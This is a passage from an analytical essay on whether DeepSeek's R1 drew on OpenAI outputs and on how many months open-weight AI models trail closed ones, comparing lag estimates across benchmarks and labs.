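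R1-Zero is much better evidence, because DeepSeek gave it no examples to imitate. It still came close to the full o1 on the AIME. The mathematics questions it trained on came only from competitions held before 2023. The word "wait", which appears often in o1's published traces, became frequent in R1-Zero's reasoning only late in training. A base model that had read a lot of o1-style reasoning would probably have used the word from the start.

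The cold-start data, a few thousand examples that DeepSeek says it rewrote from R1-Zero's own attempts, could have included a small number of o1's answers without anyone noticing. But the model trained on these examples was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| After cold-start data | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
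| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. Whatever those examples contained, they were not the source of R1's mathematical ability, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. Supervised examples never lifted the model far above R1-Zero on these tests, and on two of the three it never returned to R1-Zero's level.

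DeepSeek also ran an experiment to address this suspicion. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model that it raised to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME dates from August 2024, before o1's release, so the starting model could not have been trained on o1's text. The trained model also solved 18.1% of the 2025 contest, against 4.6% for Alibaba's own version. That contest took place after R1's release, so memory of its questions can't explain the gain. The experiment shows that the method works without o1's traces, but not that it can reach R1's level without them, because the model is small and its 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%.

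All these figures come from DeepSeek, so anyone who thinks the company lied about its data could doubt them too. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights, which lets outsiders check the model's scores but not how DeepSeek trained it. The best independent check comes from StepFun and ByteDance, which repeated the training on a Qwen2.5 model released only a week after o1 and scored about as well as DeepSeek's own run at that size. DeepSeek's account is accurate where others could test it, but nobody has publicly repeated the run on V3-Base.

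Lewis Tunstall refereed the *Nature* paper and works on models at Hugging Face, which set out to reproduce R1 in public. He told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but based on other labs' replication attempts, he thought the recipe was probably good enough without them. He also thought it fairly clear that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". The published replications support him on the gains from reinforcement learning, but they don't establish that it reaches o1's level, since the best of them solved half of the AIME.

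### Answers from other OpenAI models

One of DeepSeek's two denials covers its pretraining data, and the other covers reasoning examples. Neither clearly covers the ordinary questions and answers that DeepSeek used to turn V3-Base into V3, its general-purpose assistant. GPT-4o's replies would have been most useful for that step.

Some of that material went into R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company reused parts of V3's training examples for writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. V3 also polished the cold-start reasoning, wrote chains of thought for some general requests, and judged the pairs of answers that DeepSeek used to train its helpfulness reward model. If V3 had learned its manner from OpenAI's models, R1 would have picked up some of it in each of these ways.

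Training on OpenAI's outputs would have had little effect on R1's reasoning. General examples make up 22% of R1's supervised set but only 6% of its tokens, because they are short. R1-Zero used none of them and already matched o1 in mathematics and science. OpenAI's answers could still have saved DeepSeek some of the work of collecting and checking its own, and perhaps some weeks in developing V3, but DeepSeek would not have learned from them how to train a reasoning model.

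The claim that DeepSeek deliberately copied GPT-4o's answers is harder to rule out than the claim that it copied o1's reasoning traces, but it does less to explain the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. Many developers could have copied GPT-4o's answers before September 2024, and that did not give any of them a model like o1.

### The allegations of 2026

In the months before DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic again accused it of unfairly exploiting their technology through distillation. A New York Times article, reprinted by DT Next as *AI Hegemony*, describes distillation as querying a competitor's model millions of times and copying its behaviour. The article presents the accusations as an attempt by foreign competitors to prevent another round of admiring headlines.

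The charges concern a later period, when there was more to copy. OpenAI had only just begun to sell o1 when DeepSeek was training R1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five weeks after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have trained R1 on Claude's ordinary answers but not on long reasoning from a public Claude model. For several months in 2025, by contrast, Anthropic and Google showed users their models' reasoning.

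A company that distils its competitors' models in 2026 is somewhat more likely to have done so in 2024. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that DeepSeek used o1's outputs for R1. Suppose a company that had done so would have an 80% chance of distilling again later, and one that had not would have a 50% chance of starting, because the practice had become easier and more common. If the 2026 charges are true, the reader's belief should rise to about 29%. The increase stays small unless a company that had not distilled before would be very unlikely to start later.

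Nolan pointed out in January 2025 that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data. OpenAI's records of who queried o1 in the autumn of 2024 could considerably reduce the uncertainty, particularly if they showed that accounts linked to DeepSeek used it heavily before R1 was finished.

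## Whether later techniques were copied as fast

DeepSeek matched o1's published scores in 130 days, but one case can't show how long a lead usually lasts. Open models have since caught up with several later closed models, and a number of groups have measured the delay. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the difference comes from how they measure it.

### How to measure a lag

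*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days from when customers could first use a closed model that scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were published. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind | Closed model that got there first |
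|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 | GPT-4o |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 | Probably GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed model for the last two rows, and counting back from the release dates gives the others. His 130 days for R1 is also the time between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and R1's release, but he counts from o1-preview because he includes only models that customers could use in September 2024. On this broad index, R1 did no better than o1-preview, although it had matched the full o1 in contest mathematics.

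An open model's lag is shortest on its release day and grows daily until the next open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, against 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

The lag between closed and open models is usually shorter when counted back from an open model than when counted forward from a closed one. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.3 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and the first open model to pass it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 and came out 286 days later, on 27 January 2026. But the first closed model to reach K2.5's score was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so Raschka's rule would put K2.5 only 173 days behind.

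*How far behind are open models* (2026), from the team that runs WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, distinguishes these two views. A company that wants to know how long its new model will stay ahead needs the forward-looking figure, but nobody can know that figure until an open model catches up, so the team looks backward, as Raschka does. The choice matters just as much for Llama 3.1 405B. It was 71 days behind GPT-4o, but an earlier article on WeirdML scores, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that open models had taken more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4.

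### Why the estimates differ

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months. In May 2026 it put the average at four months, based on the gap on every day from 1 January to 28 May.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Scores on the index have a margin of error, so Epoch AI re-estimates them many times from resampled test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these re-estimates. For example, if an open model scores 148, a closed one scores 150, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2 points, the open model comes out ahead about 16% of the time. It therefore counts as level, though it is probably weaker. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Six months seems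 the better estimate, because the open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI likens that to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days apart.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This is longer than the lag for open models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The difference is partly because Epoch AI used a stricter rule here, treating two models as level only if their scores were within one point, and partly because many of the best early open models were American, notably Meta's. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

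The WeirdML team found even longer lags. It set thresholds on 17 tests, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI suspects the same and warns that its own index may understate the gap.

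The private figure may be somewhat too high, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have inflated closed models' scores. The team used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge which comparisons were fair, and overruled it in several cases where they thought it was too cautious.

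The lag also depends on the kind of task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also attacked a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep planning over a long task.

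The same model, GLM-5.2, was closer to the frontier on a general index, where *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Its lag was therefore three, four or seven months, depending on the test.

Estimates of the lag vary even more for Moonshot's Kimi K3. At face value, its benchmark results suggested that it had caught up with three of the strongest American models, which had come out only 7, 37 and 49 days earlier. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which gives those figures, disputes that it had caught up. Raschka's index put K3 95 days behind. When the British and American governments' testing institutes tried it on 41 real flaws in Chrome's code, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

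SemiAnalysis reached the most optimistic conclusion about open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think models from different years should not be judged on one set of tests. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each, and find that the time halved from one era to the next. Release dates roughly fit the first halving, since Meta's Llama 2 came out 230 days after ChatGPT and R1 came out 130 days after o1.

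Three eras are a small sample for establishing a trend. The measure also leaves out anything the leader does after its first model. It counts the gap in the reasoning era as closed when R1 caught up with o1, even though OpenAI had already announced o3.

### Three techniques after o1

General indexes average over many abilities, so they cannot show how long a particular technique stayed exclusive. Three advances after o1 allow a more direct comparison.

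| Advance | First closed model | First open equivalent | Days from announcement | Days from sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's contest mathematics | o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 130 | 46 |
| o3's general level | o3, December 2024 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 403 | 286 |
| Research agents | OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 277 | 277 |
| Olympiad gold in mathematics | OpenAI's experimental model, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 131 | Not on sale |

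The date for o3 uses Epoch AI's index and requires a higher score. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.2 on this index, slightly below o1's 142.8 and not close to o3, although some coverage described it as approaching o3. If a one-point shortfall counts as a match, as in Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States, DeepSeek's V3.2 matched o3 on 1 December 2025, 229 days after o3 went on sale.

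Research agents are models that search the web over many steps, read what they find, run code and write a report with sources. OpenAI released deep research, an agent built on a version of o3, on 2 February 2025. Within about a day Hugging Face published an open copy of the software around the model, but it still used OpenAI's o1 as the model. The copy scored 55% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, against 67% for OpenAI's agent.

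The software around the model was easier to copy and took a day, but an open model that could do the research itself took much longer. In September 2025 Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-weight model trained for the purpose. By the companies' own figures, it beat OpenAI's agent on a set of very hard exam questions, 32.9% to 26.6%, but lost on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts online, 43.4% to 51.5%. In November, Kimi K2 Thinking scored a reported 60.2% on BrowseComp. The lag was therefore between seven and a half and nine months, depending on which model counts as the match.

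OpenAI's olympiad result was harder to match than o1's mathematics, because the International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released on 27 November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and used it to reward another for writing proofs. DeepSeek also added a check that the faults were real, because invented ones would spoil the training. It reported that the model solved five of the six 2025 problems, the same number OpenAI had reported in July. The problems had been public for four months by then, so this is weaker evidence than a result from the contest itself.

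The olympiad case also shows how much private models can distort a measured lag. Google announced a gold-medal result two days after OpenAI, but by late November neither company had sold the model that won. Raschka counts only models that customers can use, and by that rule DeepSeek had no lag. The lag is 131 days if counted from OpenAI's announcement, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it had been able to reach that level before July. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that closed companies may hold back their best models, so any lag measured from public releases is likely to be too short.

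### Whether lags grew with spending

Amodei and SemiAnalysis had predicted that lags would lengthen as the leaders spent more on training. Published estimates differ on whether this has happened. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a gap that has narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, while the WeirdML team describes one that has widened since January 2025. Both can be right because the two trends start at different times. Open models were more than a year behind GPT-4 in early 2024 but unusually close to the leading models when R1 appeared in January 2025.

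The table uses Epoch AI's index for a more consistent comparison. It gives the time from when each OpenAI model went on sale to the first open model with a higher score.

| OpenAI model | On sale | Score | First open model to pass it | Score | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba), 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 232 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 286 |
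| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 256 |

Open models took longer to match o3, which used ten times as much training compute as o1, but less time to match GPT-5. Differences of a month or two mean little, because they depend on when companies chose to release their models and on score margins of several points. On these figures, the lag has been roughly constant at eight or nine months, and a simple version of the prediction fails.

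The prediction was more accurate about who would catch up. xAI's Grok 4 passed o3's score 84 days after o3 went on sale, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5's after 103 days. The best open developers needed about 280 days to catch up with o3 and about 250 to catch up with GPT-5. With o1, DeepSeek and Moonshot had caught up before xAI and Anthropic, despite having far fewer chips. Budgets seem to have mattered more after 2024, as Amodei expected. However, xAI and Google also have more staff, data and paying customers than most open developers, so compute may not be the whole reason.

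Amodei's argument also depends on the ratio between the leader's budget and the follower's, which may not have changed much. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between the United States and China has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. If so, Amodei's argument implies a constant lag.

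The size of the lag is harder to explain. If the cost of a given result falls to a quarter each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 20 months behind (log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years). Open developers have been eight or nine months behind by the strict measure and less by the others, so something besides their budgets must be helping them. Epoch AI considers three possibilities: better ideas than the leaders have, copying the leaders' ideas, and training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). It doubts that either kind of idea favours poor companies, since rich ones also have good researchers and can read the open models' papers. It thinks distillation may cut the compute needed several-fold. If the reduction is fourfold, the tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5, and the expected lag falls to about eight months. This estimate is crude because it treats total spending as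 the cost of one training run, but it makes distillation a plausible explanation for much of the difference.

Amazon's record fits the compute view poorly. It could spend many times more than Moonshot, yet its best open model was 175 days behind on release, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The same Epoch AI article still forecasts that the gap between the United States and China will grow, or at least not shrink, over the next two or three years, for much the same reasons Amodei gives. It quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap may already be widening.

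### Whether secrecy made a difference

In 2025, Anthropic and Google joined OpenAI in hiding much of their models' raw reasoning. If this slowed everyone, even the richest followers should have taken longer to catch up. Counting from the announcement of each OpenAI model, xAI and Anthropic showed their first reasoning models 158 and 165 days after o1, xAI passed o3 after 201 days, and Google passed GPT-5 after 103. These gaps show no sign of a steady increase among companies that could afford to compete.

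The olympiad model is the strongest evidence against the claim that secrecy lengthens lags. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its method and sold no access, so no competitor could study the model's behaviour or train on its outputs. An open equivalent still arrived after 131 days, compared with 130 days between o1 and R1. Ryan Greenblatt suggested that competitors learned about o1 mainly by using it, but that cannot explain this case. Competitors may have needed only the announcement that a general language model could perform this well on olympiad problems, or Google and DeepSeek may have been close already. Google's result came too soon after OpenAI's to have been influenced by it.

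Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind Claude Fable 5.1 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a competitor's new method immediately would need about three months for a new training run, so Moonshot must have been well into its own work when Anthropic released its model. A short lag between two models may mean only that the companies were working in parallel.

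Secrecy could matter more for followers that rely on distillation, and a test on rich companies would miss this. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times what it takes to distil R1. Poorer competitors might fall further behind if a company cut off such access completely, but no leading developer has managed this while still selling its best model, so the effect is unmeasured.

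Distillation also makes a follower's scores less informative. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the 7-billion-weight version scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH (92.8% against 97.3%) but much worse on GPQA Diamond (49.1% against 71.5%). It had learned to solve contest problems without gaining R1's scientific knowledge. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. A company can distil only what the other model will write, and closed models often refuse to write attacks.

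AISI's comparison has a similar weakness as a forecast. It found that open models took 4 to 7 months to catch up with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. That is the upper end of AISI's range, though Epoch AI used a different set of tests.

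### How fast secrets leak in other industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly industrial technology leaks to rivals in 1985, using data from 100 American firms. He found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year. Manufacturers were therefore losing their secrets quite fast long before anyone could download a competitor's product.

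Mansfield found that information took a year to reach rivals. R1 took 130 days, about a third of that, and most of the waits measured since then are also shorter than a year. But the lags for AI models also include the time rivals needed to build their own, so the comparison understates how quickly the know-how spread. If DeepSeek did find o1's core ideas independently, the comparison may instead overstate that speed, because no secret leaked and the 130 days measure a rediscovery.

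*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) used citations to track how published research spread. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI developers move faster. ByteDance improved on GRPO in March 2025, 13 months after DeepSeek first published the algorithm and two months after R1 made it famous.

The closest parallel to o1 may be AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. The team took about 80 days longer than DeepSeek took with o1, but it had far less money than DeepMind and no way to distil a competitor's written reasoning.
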